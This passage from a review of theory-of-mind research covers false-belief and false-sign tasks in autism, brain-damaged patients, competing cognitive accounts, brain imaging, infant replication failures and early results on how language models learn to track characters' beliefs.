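2. The experimenter hides an object without showing the child which box it is in.
3. The arrow turns behind a screen and then stays fixed.
4. The experimenter swaps the boxes.
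5. The child briefly sees where the arrow points and has to find the object, which is in the other box.

Autistic children with a verbal age of 4 to 10 failed both this task and a matching false-belief task, as did typical children aged 3 to 5. Typical children aged 5 to 7 usually passed both. The autistic children did well on control tasks that required them to remember the events or suppress an obvious response, so neither demand alone explains their failure.

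The sign results are the best evidence that autistic children's difficulty extends beyond reasoning about minds, but a belief-specific deficit could still explain them. People put up signs to inform other people, so a child might understand a sign by thinking about what somebody meant to tell them. A child who had trouble reasoning about minds would then have trouble with signs too. This is less likely with a motor-driven arrow than with an ordinary signpost, but still possible.

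### Is there a general deficit in autism?

Morton Ann Gernsbacher and M. Remi Yergeau argued in 2019 that the evidence doesn't support the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. In their view, studies often fail to replicate the original findings, many autistic people pass the tests, and many people who are not autistic fail them. They also argue that the tests depend heavily on language, so groups with different language abilities could get different scores for that reason.

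Results from older and more verbal participants fit this criticism. Eigsti and Irvine, in *Verbal mediation of theory of mind in verbal adolescents*, found no difference in accuracy on a false-belief task between autistic and typical adolescents. The participants did a second task at the same time, and when that task occupied their use of language, the autistic adolescents were slower on false beliefs than on true ones. They could solve the problem, though they may have done so by talking themselves through it.

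Defenders of the deficit have two main replies. The first is that it also appears in tests without language. In *Do children with autism have a theory of mind?*, Colle, Baron-Cohen and Hill (2007) used a nonverbal false-belief test to compare autistic children who had little language with children who had specific language impairment, a disorder that mainly affects language. The autistic group was specifically impaired, and the study concluded that understanding false beliefs is to some extent independent of language ability. Poor language therefore cannot be the whole explanation. However, the comparison does not test whether the autistic children had trouble with beliefs in particular or with any kind of misrepresentation.

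The second reply is that autistic people who answer correctly when asked about beliefs may still not think about them spontaneously. Atsushi Senju and colleagues showed participants a video in which a puppet puts a ball in a box while a woman watches. A phone rings behind her, and while she looks away the puppet removes the ball. Typical two-year-olds then looked toward the window she would reach through to get to the box where she last saw the ball. Autistic children and adults showed no such preference.

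Leekam doubts that this video tests belief attribution. A viewer could pass by learning that the woman reaches toward the side she was facing, the kind of behavior rule that Povinelli attributed to chimpanzees. Cecilia Heyes suggested instead that the ringing phone distracts viewers and makes some of them forget where the ball was. But the difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for how much participants looked at the woman's face, so simply failing to watch her doesn't explain it.

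The claim that autistic people in general cannot attribute beliefs is therefore too strong. More plausibly, many learn to do so later, or do it less readily when nobody asks them to.

Autism is also difficult to use as evidence about what belief reasoning depends on, because autistic children develop differently for years before they take a test. By then, an early difference in attention or language may have affected many other abilities. Apperly and colleagues therefore distinguish what a child needs to *acquire* belief reasoning from what an adult needs to *use* it. Adults who acquired it normally and then suffered brain damage provide better evidence about use.

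### Eleven patients with brain damage

As of 2005, no published study had compared reasoning about beliefs with reasoning about photographs in brain-damaged patients. Apperly and colleagues made this comparison in 11 patients with damage to the temporal, parietal or frontal lobes. All had been injured at least three years earlier, so their abilities were unlikely to be changing much.

The patients watched videos and tried to work out which of two identical boxes held an object, without seeing inside the boxes before answering. In the belief version, a woman looks into both boxes and leaves the room. A man swaps the boxes. She comes back and puts a marker on the box she thinks contains the object, and the patient has to point to the other one. In the photograph version, the woman photographs the open boxes, and the man swaps them and then shows the patient the photograph. Again, the correct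 answer is the other box.

This design avoids several problems with earlier photograph tasks. Patients aren't asked a test question about the photograph, which they could misunderstand. They don't know where the object is, so they don't have to suppress its true location while working out that the clue is wrong. The photograph is also a clue to where the object is *now*, so it misrepresents the present, as a false sign does. This answers Perner's objection.

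Other trials checked whether patients could do each part of the task:

| Trial in the photograph version | What happens | What the patient has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory control | The patient sees the photograph before the man swaps the boxes | Keep track of the swap |
| Inhibition control | The man openly moves the object, then shows the old photograph | Point away from the box in the photograph |
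| True photograph | The man does not swap the boxes | Point to the box in the photograph |

The last type is for detecting patients who always point to the opposite box. Each type had 12 trials, and a patient had to answer at least 10 correctly to do reliably better than guessing.

Of the 11 patients, seven failed both the belief and the photograph trials, and four passed both. If we randomly reassigned the photograph results among the patients, the chance of an exact match with the belief results would be 1 in 330. All the patients did the belief task 10 to 14 months before the photograph task, so practice or recovery should have improved their photograph scores and can't easily explain the match.

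Three of the patients who failed, DB, PF and RH, had damage around the left temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. In the belief version, they answered every memory and inhibition control correctly. In the photograph version, they made only one or two errors, all on memory controls. They could remember the swap and point away from the box the clue indicated, but they couldn't work out that the clue was wrong.

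Apperly and colleagues consider three explanations. General reasoning may handle both beliefs and photographs, and these patients may lack some part of it that the controls don't measure. Alternatively, the brain may have a mechanism specialized for metarepresentation, which handles both. Finally, the damage may have affected two neighboring systems, one for beliefs and one for something else that the photograph task requires. Apperly and colleagues find this last explanation less plausible because it assumes two deficits when one would be enough, but they can't rule it out. PF also answered all 12 questions correctly on a test of reasoning about what would have been true if something else had happened, so PF, at least, could still reason about some alternatives to reality.

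The study is evidence against separating reasoning about beliefs from reasoning about other representations, but seven patients who failed the belief task are too few to show that belief-specific damage never happens. If a third of all patients who fail the belief task could still pass the photograph task, a sample of seven would include no such patient about 6% of the time.

### Patients who fail for different reasons

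Someone can fail a false-belief task and still be able to reason about beliefs. WBA, a patient with damage to the right frontal and temporal lobes, was one of the four who passed both versions above. But he failed false-belief tasks in which he knew where the object really was. He also answered from his own point of view when asked about other people's desires, emotions and visual experiences. He could infer a belief, but had trouble setting aside what he knew or wanted.

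*Error analyses reveal contrasting deficits in "theory of mind"*, by Samson, Apperly and Humphreys, compares WBA with PF on a task with three possible answers. A neighbor watches through a window as someone puts a passport in a pizza box. After the neighbor leaves, the person replaces the passport with scissors. The task is to say what the neighbor thinks is in the box. The correct answer is "passport." Someone who reports their own knowledge would answer "scissors," and someone who goes by the look of the box would answer "pizza."

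WBA was right on all 16 trials in which the neighbor saw the change, but on only 2 of the 16 in which the neighbor missed it. All of WBA's errors were the equivalent of "scissors", while all but one of PF's were the equivalent of "pizza". PF made some "pizza" errors even when the neighbor had seen everything, so PF was not simply forgetting that the neighbor had left.

All of PF's errors came in the first half of the test. After a short break, and without any feedback, PF answered every question correctly. This suggests that PF still knew how beliefs work after the damage but did not reliably use that knowledge. PF had also improved between two earlier false-belief tasks, failing one that asked only where the object was and then doing perfectly on one that asked which box a character would open.

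Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues (2016), in *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage*, found the same difference in two more patients, IM and KV. The damage that IM and KV had in common was almost entirely in the back part of the left temporo-parietal junction. Both did four tasks, with 12 false-belief trials in each:

| Question | Does the patient know the truth? | IM | KV |
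| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which box is the object in? | No | 0 | 0 |
| What is in the box? | No | Well below controls | 2 |
| Which box will the woman open first? | Yes | 11 | 12 |
| What does the neighbor think is in the box? | Yes | 12 | 12 |

Someone guessing between the two boxes would get about six right, so to score zero, IM and KV must have consistently trusted the woman's clue, even though they had seen the man swap the boxes while she was out. When the question directed their attention to what she would do, they had almost no trouble working out that she was mistaken.

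The two kinds of task also differ in difficulty. In the tasks that IM and KV failed, they didn't know what the other person had seen, so they had to realize that the person was wrong without knowing exactly what the person believed. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* (Biervoye, Meert and colleagues, 2018) reports that 124 healthy adults averaged 88% on false beliefs when they didn't know where the object was, and 99% when they did. But difficulty is unlikely to explain a score of zero. None of the healthy adults did as badly as IM and KV, and WBA passed the harder task but failed the easier one.

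These patients make the joint failures on beliefs and photographs harder to interpret. Both tasks asked where the object was, not what the woman thought or what the photograph showed, so the patient had to notice unprompted that the clue was out of date. DB, PF and RH may have failed both tasks because they did not notice this. If so, the tasks share a process for noticing misleading clues, but the reasoning that follows could still be separate for beliefs and photographs. Asking directly what the woman thought and what the photograph showed would be a better test.

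The effects on everyday life were subtle. IM and KV described healthy relationships with family and friends, and both scored in the normal range on an empathy questionnaire. When asked more specific questions, they said that since their injuries they had more often misunderstood what people meant or intended, mainly when people left it implicit. These are self-reports, and IM and KV may have missed other hints without noticing.

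Patients rarely seem to lose the concept of belief itself. In their later study, Biervoye and colleagues tested 21 patients, most of whom had had a stroke or had Alzheimer's disease. Three had trouble setting aside their own view, and two had trouble considering another person's view without a prompt. Three others did equally badly on both kinds of task, which could have meant that they no longer understood beliefs. But two of them passed the belief questions on a simpler test. The third failed that test too, specifically on the belief questions. That patient is the best candidate for having lost the concept, but the researchers did not test whether the patient could still reason about false signs or photographs.

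### Belief reasoning without grammar

Some people with severely impaired grammar can still reason about beliefs, which suggests that this reasoning doesn't require embedded sentences such as "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket." In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported on a patient with severe aphasia, a loss of language due to brain damage, who could no longer use grammar properly but still solved problems about false beliefs and physical causes. In 2006, Apperly and colleagues described another patient with severely impaired grammar, who could even work out what one person believed about another person's belief.

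The non-verbal box tasks support the same conclusion. PH, a patient with aphasia, passed both the belief and the photograph versions. So did WBA, whose stroke had impaired his use and understanding of short grammatical words. PF failed both but had no language impairment serious enough to explain it. Across all the patients who had taken the belief task, Apperly and colleagues found no reliable relationship between belief scores and separate tests of language, working memory or inhibition.

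The evidence is stronger for language than for photographs because the dissociation runs in both directions. PH reasoned well about beliefs despite poor language, while PF had adequate language but often failed to reason about beliefs. However, PF's failure depended on how the experimenter asked the question, so the double dissociation is between language and *using* belief reasoning unprompted. It does not show that brain damage can destroy belief reasoning and leave language intact.

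Grammar is also only one part of language. Apperly and colleagues note that nobody had established how losing the meanings of words affects belief reasoning. The aphasic patients had also used language normally for decades before their injuries. Deaf children who learn to sign late have trouble reasoning about false beliefs, so children may need language to learn about beliefs even if adults can later reason about them without grammar.

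## Does the human mind have a dedicated mechanism for belief reasoning?

No patient studied so far has clearly lost the ability to reason about beliefs but kept the ability to reason about misleading signs. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether such a patient could exist, because they have different accounts of how people work out what someone else believes. Some accounts include a part of the mind that handles only mental states, while others explain belief reasoning using abilities that people also use for many other purposes.

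Brain imaging provides fairly good evidence that a small region on the right side of the brain responds more to beliefs than to photographs, maps or signs. This evidence doesn't show that losing the region would impair only belief reasoning. The evidence from infant studies for an innate mechanism is now much weaker than it once seemed.

### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known description of a dedicated mental mechanism in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A module in Fodor's sense handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and has a fixed place in the brain. It also develops on a regular schedule and breaks down in characteristic ways. Above all, it is encapsulated, meaning it can't draw on most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone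 who has just measured them.

Belief reasoning doesn't seem encapsulated. To predict where Sally will look, we might need to know that her brother texts her, that the basket is transparent, or that she distrusts Anne. Fodor doubted that any system for working out what is true could be modular, because any fact might be relevant. Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny applied this objection to social judgment, using the example of detective stories, in which a remote fact often settles whether a suspect is credible.

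*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) defends the philosopher Peter Carruthers's reply that a mechanism could request a few facts at a time from anywhere in the mind without having access to all of them at once. The paper compares this to SQL, a programming language for searching databases. SQL has no built-in facts about apartments, but it can find the ten cheapest in a table that a programmer supplies. Similarly, a dedicated mechanism could contain rules about how seeing leads to believing and get its facts about baskets from elsewhere in the mind.

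This reply shows that a dedicated mechanism is possible, though it weakens the criterion that mattered most to Fodor. The remaining claim is that some part of the mind specializes in reasoning about mental states, which is all that separate machinery requires.

### Accounts with a dedicated part

In the account Alan Leslie set out with Brian Scholl in 1999, a theory-of-mind mechanism takes in what Sally has seen and done and produces candidate beliefs, such as that the marble is in the box or that it is in the basket. The true belief is the default, because people are usually right about ordinary facts. A selection processor suppresses that default when there is reason to. Sally was absent when the marble was moved, so the output is "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket".

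Problems with the two parts should cause different errors. Someone without the theory-of-mind mechanism should have trouble with beliefs but not with photographs or signs, which is how Leslie explains autistic children's results. Someone with a weak selection processor should answer correctly when Sally's belief is true but give the marble's actual location when her belief is false. Leslie thinks typical three-year-olds are in this position. It also fits the patient WBA, who could infer another person's belief but not set aside what he knew. In Leslie's account, the theory-of-mind mechanism also handles desires and pretending, so losing it would affect those too.

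Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems. The fast one develops early and tracks only registrations, meaning where an agent last encountered an object. The slow one develops later, depends on general abilities such as memory, and represents actual beliefs. For example, a boy sees the red side of a ball as it goes into a basket. The ball's other side is blue, and he doesn't know that this is the blue ball he wants. The fast system links him to the ball and its location but not to how he thinks of it, so it wrongly predicts that he will look for the blue ball in the basket. The slow system can take into account what he doesn't know and predict his search correctly.

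If only the slow system failed, a person could still look ahead to where Sally will go but couldn't explain why she would go there or handle cases like the two-colored ball. If only the fast system failed, the person would answer questions about beliefs correctly but wouldn't automatically anticipate what Sally does.

### Accounts without one

Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argue that children learn about minds much as scientists develop theories. Children observe what people see, say and do, and infer general principles, such as that people look for things where they believe them to be. On this view, three-year-olds explain behavior by desires and perceptions, and add beliefs when these explanations fail too often. A child could lack a theory of minds and still understand physics, just as an adult can understand physics without knowing chemistry. But damage to the learning process itself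 should affect many subjects.

Simulation theorists, such as the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, think we need much less theory. They think we predict what Sally will do by pretending to have her beliefs and desires, running our own decision-making on them, and attributing the result to her. If our decision-making failed, both our own choices and our predictions of hers would get worse. If we could no longer keep our own knowledge out of the simulation, we would predict that she will go to the box.

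In Josef Perner's account, children develop a general ability to understand that a belief, a sign or a map can represent the world as different from how it is. This ability, called metarepresentation, applies to anything that represents something, and it keeps what is represented separate from the facts. Without it, children should fail with false signs as well as false beliefs, as they did in the studies by Leekam and colleagues.

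Valerie Stone and Philip Gerrans accept that people have specialized systems for simple social inputs, such as where someone is looking, but they think general abilities use those inputs to work out what someone believes. *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (Saxe and Baron-Cohen, 2006) describes their argument from parsimony, which is that a separate mechanism for beliefs is unnecessary because metarepresentation and the ability to suppress an obvious answer are enough to explain success on false-belief tasks. Their account predicts that damage could impair gaze following or metarepresentation, but could not impair reasoning about beliefs alone.

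Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argued in 2014 that adults teach children to read minds, much as they teach them to read print. In their view, adults do this largely by talking about what people think and want. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from deaf people in Nicaragua. Saxe and Baron-Cohen report that those who joined a signing community before the age of eight did better on nonverbal false-belief tasks than those who joined later, but the number of years they had been signing didn't predict their scores. Among deaf children with hearing parents, a mother's use of words for mental states predicted her child's performance even after accounting for the child's own language skills.

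This evidence shows that conversation matters, but an innate mechanism might also need conversation to develop normally. A mechanism can also be both learned and dedicated. Nobody is born able to read, yet literate adults have a brain region that responds strongly to written words, and damage to it can impair reading without impairing speech. So even if Heyes is right, adults might have a brain region used almost entirely for reasoning about minds.

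### A language without "thinks"

Chandra and colleagues give a precise way to describe removing belief reasoning. They treat a theory of mind as a small programming language whose grammar contains words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". They compare understanding a particular situation to writing a short program in that language. Their example is memo, a language that cognitive scientists use to model social reasoning.

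In memo, "knows" points to the observer's own record of a fact, while "thinks" creates a separate record that may differ from it. Chandra and colleagues delete the grammar rule for "thinks", along with "observes", a statement for updating beliefs. The reduced language, memo-junior, can't represent false beliefs. In a well-known test, a child discovers that a candy box contains a pencil and has to say what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. A program in memo gives the friend a separate record that says "candy". The closest program in memo-junior gives the friend access to the observer's record, so it makes the same mistake as three-year-olds and predicts that the friend will expect a pencil.

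Memo-junior retains much of full memo after the deletion. For example, it can still represent that an adult likes broccoli and a child prefers crackers. This is because "wants" works by looking ahead in the program to what could happen next, which doesn't require a separate record of the world. This may explain why children understand desires before beliefs. Every memo-junior program also runs in full memo, so the deletion doesn't affect programs that never used the missing rule.

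One of the paper's examples shows how the deletion could still affect predictions about physical objects. An agent jumps while crossing an area that the observer can't see, and the observer infers that there is a wall there. If the agent jumps 90% of the time when there is a wall and 10% of the time when there isn't, a jump raises the probability of a wall from 50% to 90%. The program passes the physics to a separate simulator, but it uses "thinks" and "observes" to represent the observer's uncertainty about the wall, so it wouldn't run in memo-junior as written. A programmer might be able to rewrite it, but the example shows that a rule for representing false beliefs can have other uses.

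The model shows that a mind could be built this way, but it doesn't show that the human mind is. Chandra and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that three-year-olds fail because they can't represent false beliefs. They also note that "knows" appears 87 times in 24 published memo programs and "thinks" only 43 times, and say this fits the view that knowledge is the more basic concept. But those counts partly reflect which situations researchers chose to model.

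### The right temporo-parietal junction

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people as they read short stories, some about false beliefs and others about outdated photographs. Subtracting one response from the other should largely cancel out activity due to reading and memory. The right temporo-parietal junction responded more to the stories about beliefs.

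Perner and colleagues used maps and signs to address the objection that photographs are outdated rather than false. Saxe and Baron-Cohen list three requirements for a brain region specialized for representing beliefs: it must respond reliably to stories about beliefs, respond less to matched stories about other representations, and respond equally to nonmental stories with and without metarepresentation. The right temporo-parietal junction met all three. This result is hard to reconcile with Perner's own view that belief reasoning is one use of a general ability.

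The left temporo-parietal junction responded to both mental and nonmental representations, which may help explain why DB, PF and RH, the patients with damage there, failed tasks about both beliefs and photographs. Their failures are therefore weak evidence against a belief-specific region on the right.

Comparing beliefs with photographs still doesn't separate two processes. Apperly and colleagues point out that readers have to work out what Sally believes and also resist interference from what they know to be true. A region that responds more to beliefs than to photographs could be doing either.

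In 2008, Jason Mitchell reported that redirecting attention activated a brain region that overlapped substantially with the one for beliefs. People in his study watched for a target after an arrow indicated where it would probably appear, and they had to redirect their attention when it appeared on the other side. This is a more serious problem for the idea of a dedicated mechanism. If the two tasks use the same neurons, the region may do something more general, such as switching between what a person expected and what is there.

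In *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* (2009), Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues suspected that Mitchell's images were too coarse. They scanned 21 adults on both tasks, using measurement units about one-fourteenth the volume of Mitchell's. The peak for attention was 6 to 10 mm above the peak for beliefs, or about two of Mitchell's units. In the 11 people who showed clear activity for both tasks, only 3% of the active area on average responded to both.

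The separation wasn't complete. As in Mitchell's study, the region defined by one task also responded somewhat to the other, which Scholz and colleagues attribute to signal spreading between neighboring areas. *Rethinking the role of the rTPJ in attention and social cognition*, a 2013 meta-analysis, also found separate locations for detecting targets and for theory of mind. In *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016) used five tasks involving social reasoning, attention and memory. They found that some parts of the junction were specific to attributing beliefs or to attention, but one part on the right was active in all five tasks. Specialization therefore varies across parts of the right temporo-parietal junction.

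More recent studies suggest that averaging across people exaggerates overlap. Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, scanned 10 people for about eight hours each. They studied the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that people use for planning and self-control. The main control network occupied 36% of this area on the averaged map, but an average of 25% in individuals. Theory-of-mind tasks mostly activated small adjacent patches of a different network. In two people, some of these patches were in places that are labeled as control on the averaged map. *Individualized mapping of functional brain networks in older adulthood* (2026) found that individual maps also explained activity during a false-belief task better than averaged maps did.

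### Why selective activity doesn't show free removal

These findings support separate machinery, but showing that it could be removed without impairing other abilities requires more evidence. A region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Social Communication* reproduces a brain image of a patient with damage to the anterior cingulate, near the middle of the brain. Ten imaging studies had found activity there during theory-of-mind tasks, but the patient had no trouble with such tasks.

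A brain region that responds more strongly to stories about beliefs may also contribute to other tasks. Suppose its response rises by three units for stories about beliefs and by two for stories about signs. Subtracting the second response from the first leaves only a one-unit difference, but losing the region might impair reasoning about both beliefs and signs. Saxe and colleagues found that regions for general abilities, such as suppressing a wrong answer, responded equally to stories about beliefs and photographs. Subtraction doesn't reveal these regions, even though belief reasoning may depend on them.

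Brain damage may not show whether two groups of neurons do different jobs, because a stroke can easily destroy both if they are less than a centimeter apart. Scholz and colleagues note that damage to the right temporo-parietal junction is the most common cause of spatial neglect, in which people fail to notice things on their left. Patients with damage there may therefore have attention problems whether or not attention and belief reasoning share any neurons.

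### Do infants track beliefs?

Infants can't yet talk about beliefs and have had little time to develop a theory of them. If they still expect people to act on false beliefs, an early-developing mechanism becomes more plausible. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a 2005 test of this by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon with 15-month-olds. An actor hid a toy, which then moved to another place while she was away. The infants looked longer when she searched in the new location than when she searched where she had left it. Because infants tend to look longer at surprising events, the researchers concluded that the infants expected her to act on her false belief.

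Leslie can explain this result by saying that infants have the theory-of-mind mechanism but can't yet select the right answer when someone asks them a question. Apperly and Butterfill can attribute it to the fast system. The infants might instead have followed a simpler rule, such as expecting people to search for things where they last saw them.

Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported in 2007 that two-year-olds also look ahead to where someone with a false belief will search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce this result in two experiments. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, also failed, although they tested 160 toddlers, used the original videos and included two of the original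 researchers. In their study, only about half the toddlers looked to the right place even when the person had no false belief, so the failure may reflect the test more than toddlers' understanding of minds.

The problem extends beyond one experiment. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) cites a survey of 65 published and unpublished studies of this kind, in which partial and failed replications outnumbered successful ones. Some of the failures involved adults. These results also weaken the evidence that autistic adults don't anticipate false beliefs spontaneously, since Atsushi Senju's group used the same kind of test.

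ManyBabies 2, a collaboration that includes researchers on both sides of the dispute, started with the easier question of whether people anticipate an agent's actions differently depending on whether the agent knows where something is. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report results from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. In an animation, a bear chases a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches the move or is away for both the first hiding and the move. The bear then enters the tunnel, and an eye tracker records which exit the viewer watches.

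The full manuscript, which Zimmer reproduces, gives estimates from which we can calculate roughly how much of the time viewers spent on the exit near the mouse, out of the time they spent looking at either exit:

| Viewers | The bear saw where the mouse went | The bear didn't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults clearly took into account what the bear had seen. But they expected a bear that knew nothing to choose the wrong exit, when it should be equally likely to choose either. They may have been using a rule of thumb that ignorant people make mistakes.

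The toddlers' results were the opposite of the researchers' prediction, and age made no clear difference. In earlier trials, in which the bear always saw the mouse hide, the toddlers had correctly looked ahead to where the bear would come out, so they could follow its goal. The later scene may have been too complicated for them. While the mouse changed boxes, adults often looked back and forth between the mouse and the watching bear, whereas toddlers mostly watched the mouse. The researchers also consider whether toddlers understood the bear's ignorance and expected the mouse to help by revealing where it was. Neither explanation has been tested, and the experiment didn't involve false beliefs.

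Other measures haven't restored support for the original claim. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025) measured 18-month-olds' pupils, which tend to widen when something surprises them. The infants showed no sign of correctly predicting what someone would do, whether that person's belief was true or false. In *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, children could move a mat to show where they expected someone to go. Some predicted correctly before they could answer in words, but 24 of the 47 moved the mat to the box containing the object whether the person's belief was true or false.

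So studies of infants provide little reliable support for an innate belief mechanism or for a fast system that tracks what others have registered. The studies don't rule out either one, since toddlers may fail because the tests demand too much attention.

### What would removing belief reasoning alone require?

The accounts disagree about whether belief reasoning can go missing by itself, and about whether a person who could still learn would get it back:

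| Account | Could belief reasoning go alone? | Could experience restore it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leslie's mechanism | Not quite: understanding of desires and pretending would go too | Probably not, except through slower workarounds |
| Two systems | Only by disabling both systems, and the slow one uses general abilities | Perhaps, if those general abilities survived |
| Theory-theory | Yes, as missing knowledge | Yes, from observing people |
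| Simulation | Only by blocking pretend beliefs, which people may also need for imagining their own choices | Not while the block remained |
| General metarepresentation | No: false signs and maps would become a problem too | Only if metarepresentation recovered |
| Stone and Gerrans | No: the general abilities have other uses | Only if those abilities recovered |
| Cultural learning | Yes, in someone who never learned it, and perhaps after damage | Yes, by being taught |
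| Small languages | Yes, if nothing else uses the deleted rule | Yes, if the learner can add rules |

The accounts that make belief reasoning easiest to leave out also tend to make it easiest to relearn. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a child might adopt "thinks" after noticing that it predicts people's behavior better than the simpler language without it. If general learning produces belief reasoning, removing it once may not be enough, because a learner who keeps watching people and trying to predict their behavior will have the evidence and incentive to learn it again.

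## How do language models learn to track what others believe?

Learning about beliefs should help language models predict their training text, because people wrote most of it and much of it describes what people think and do. But the models that researchers have followed through training learned grammar and the facts of a story well before they could predict where a character with a false belief would look for an object, and some of the smaller ones never learned to do this. The best recent models match people on several tests of belief attribution, but they still have trouble recognizing what others don't know and what they don't know themselves.

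### Why predicting text rewards tracking beliefs

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) was an early paper to argue that a language model can predict text better if it infers what the writer believes. The model is given only the words, but the writer's beliefs and desires shaped what they decided to communicate and which words they chose. Suppose a writer begins an article by promising the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else such a writer would believe, even though the claim is false and rare in the training data.

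Andreas used an invented encyclopedia to show that a language model can learn to track authors' beliefs from text alone. Some of the encyclopedia's authors believe one set of statements, A, some believe another set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels. A probe could then identify the type of author from the network's activations partway through an article with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's starting state to the average for A-authors made it write like an A-author 89% of the time.

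Inferring the author would have made the network's predictions much more accurate. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, a predictor given five statements from A can assign a probability of over 98% to the next one also coming from A, compared with only 50% for a predictor that ignores the author.

This example is much simpler than the Sally-Anne task, because the authors state their beliefs outright and never change them. The network only has to learn which statements go together. In a story, a character's beliefs depend on what the character has seen. Andreas gives some examples of GPT-3 handling this. In one, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate in the version where Pat was a physicist, and that Pat expected the ball to land first in the version where Pat had never seen the demonstration.

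Training probably gives a language model less incentive to track characters' beliefs than to learn many other things, because few words in ordinary text depend on a character having a false belief. The model may therefore learn those other things first.

### The early dispute

For a 2024 paper, Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorized them. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tests don't measure it in people.

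Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that small changes to false-belief tasks could make a language model fail them. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly expects it to contain chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks, but after changes like this one, it still answered as if the person held the original belief.

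### How well do recent models do?

The best models now do well enough on question-and-answer tests that researchers have started testing whether they can use reasoning about beliefs to achieve a goal. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to arrange events so that characters ended up with particular beliefs. For example, a model could give Sally a false belief about where her marble was by sending her out of the room and then moving it. Some tasks set up to three such goals at once, or involved beliefs about other people's beliefs.

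GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than GPT-5, and two older Claude Haiku models did worst. Sonnet 4.5 was much better at answering questions about false beliefs than at causing them, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. However, GPT-5's success depended more on the setting, such as a hotel or a military base, than people's did. The setting doesn't affect who saw what, so this suggests that GPT-5 wasn't relying only on what each character had seen.

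Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether models can take into account what a partner doesn't know. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they have to choose the same word without communicating. For instance, a baker and a chemist might see "bread," "beaker," "recipe" and "house." The best choice depends on who knows what:

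- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "recipe," which relates to both.
- If only the baker knows the other's profession, and both are aware of this, they should choose "beaker." The chemist has no reason to think of bread.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose the unrelated word, "house."

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two cases. Most of the other 13 models, mainly small open ones, did so only 20–30% of the time in the second case. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly in the third case unless prompted to think about what its partner knew. The comparison may favor Gemini somewhat, because Rocca and colleagues also used it to write the scenarios. Each combination of case and prompt had only ten games.

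A correct answer can also hide mistakes about other beliefs. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice moves a ball while Bob is away. A model correctly predicts where Bob will look but is wrong about where Bob thinks *Alice* believes the ball is. When the researchers asked models to list all the relevant beliefs in 895 stories, the best score was 62% on a measure that penalizes both missing and mistaken beliefs. Scores dropped when models had to work out which facts each character knew. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement with another model.

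Models also do well in some games that reward anticipating an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 did about as well as people at guessing when an employer would check whether an employee was working. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adapted to how many steps ahead its opponent was reasoning and outperformed people. Stronger models have come out since these evaluations, and they may not have some of the same failures.

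### What 41 open models learned from text

High scores don't show how a model learned to track beliefs, and companies rarely publish enough about their training for researchers to find out. For *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues therefore tested 41 open models from five families.

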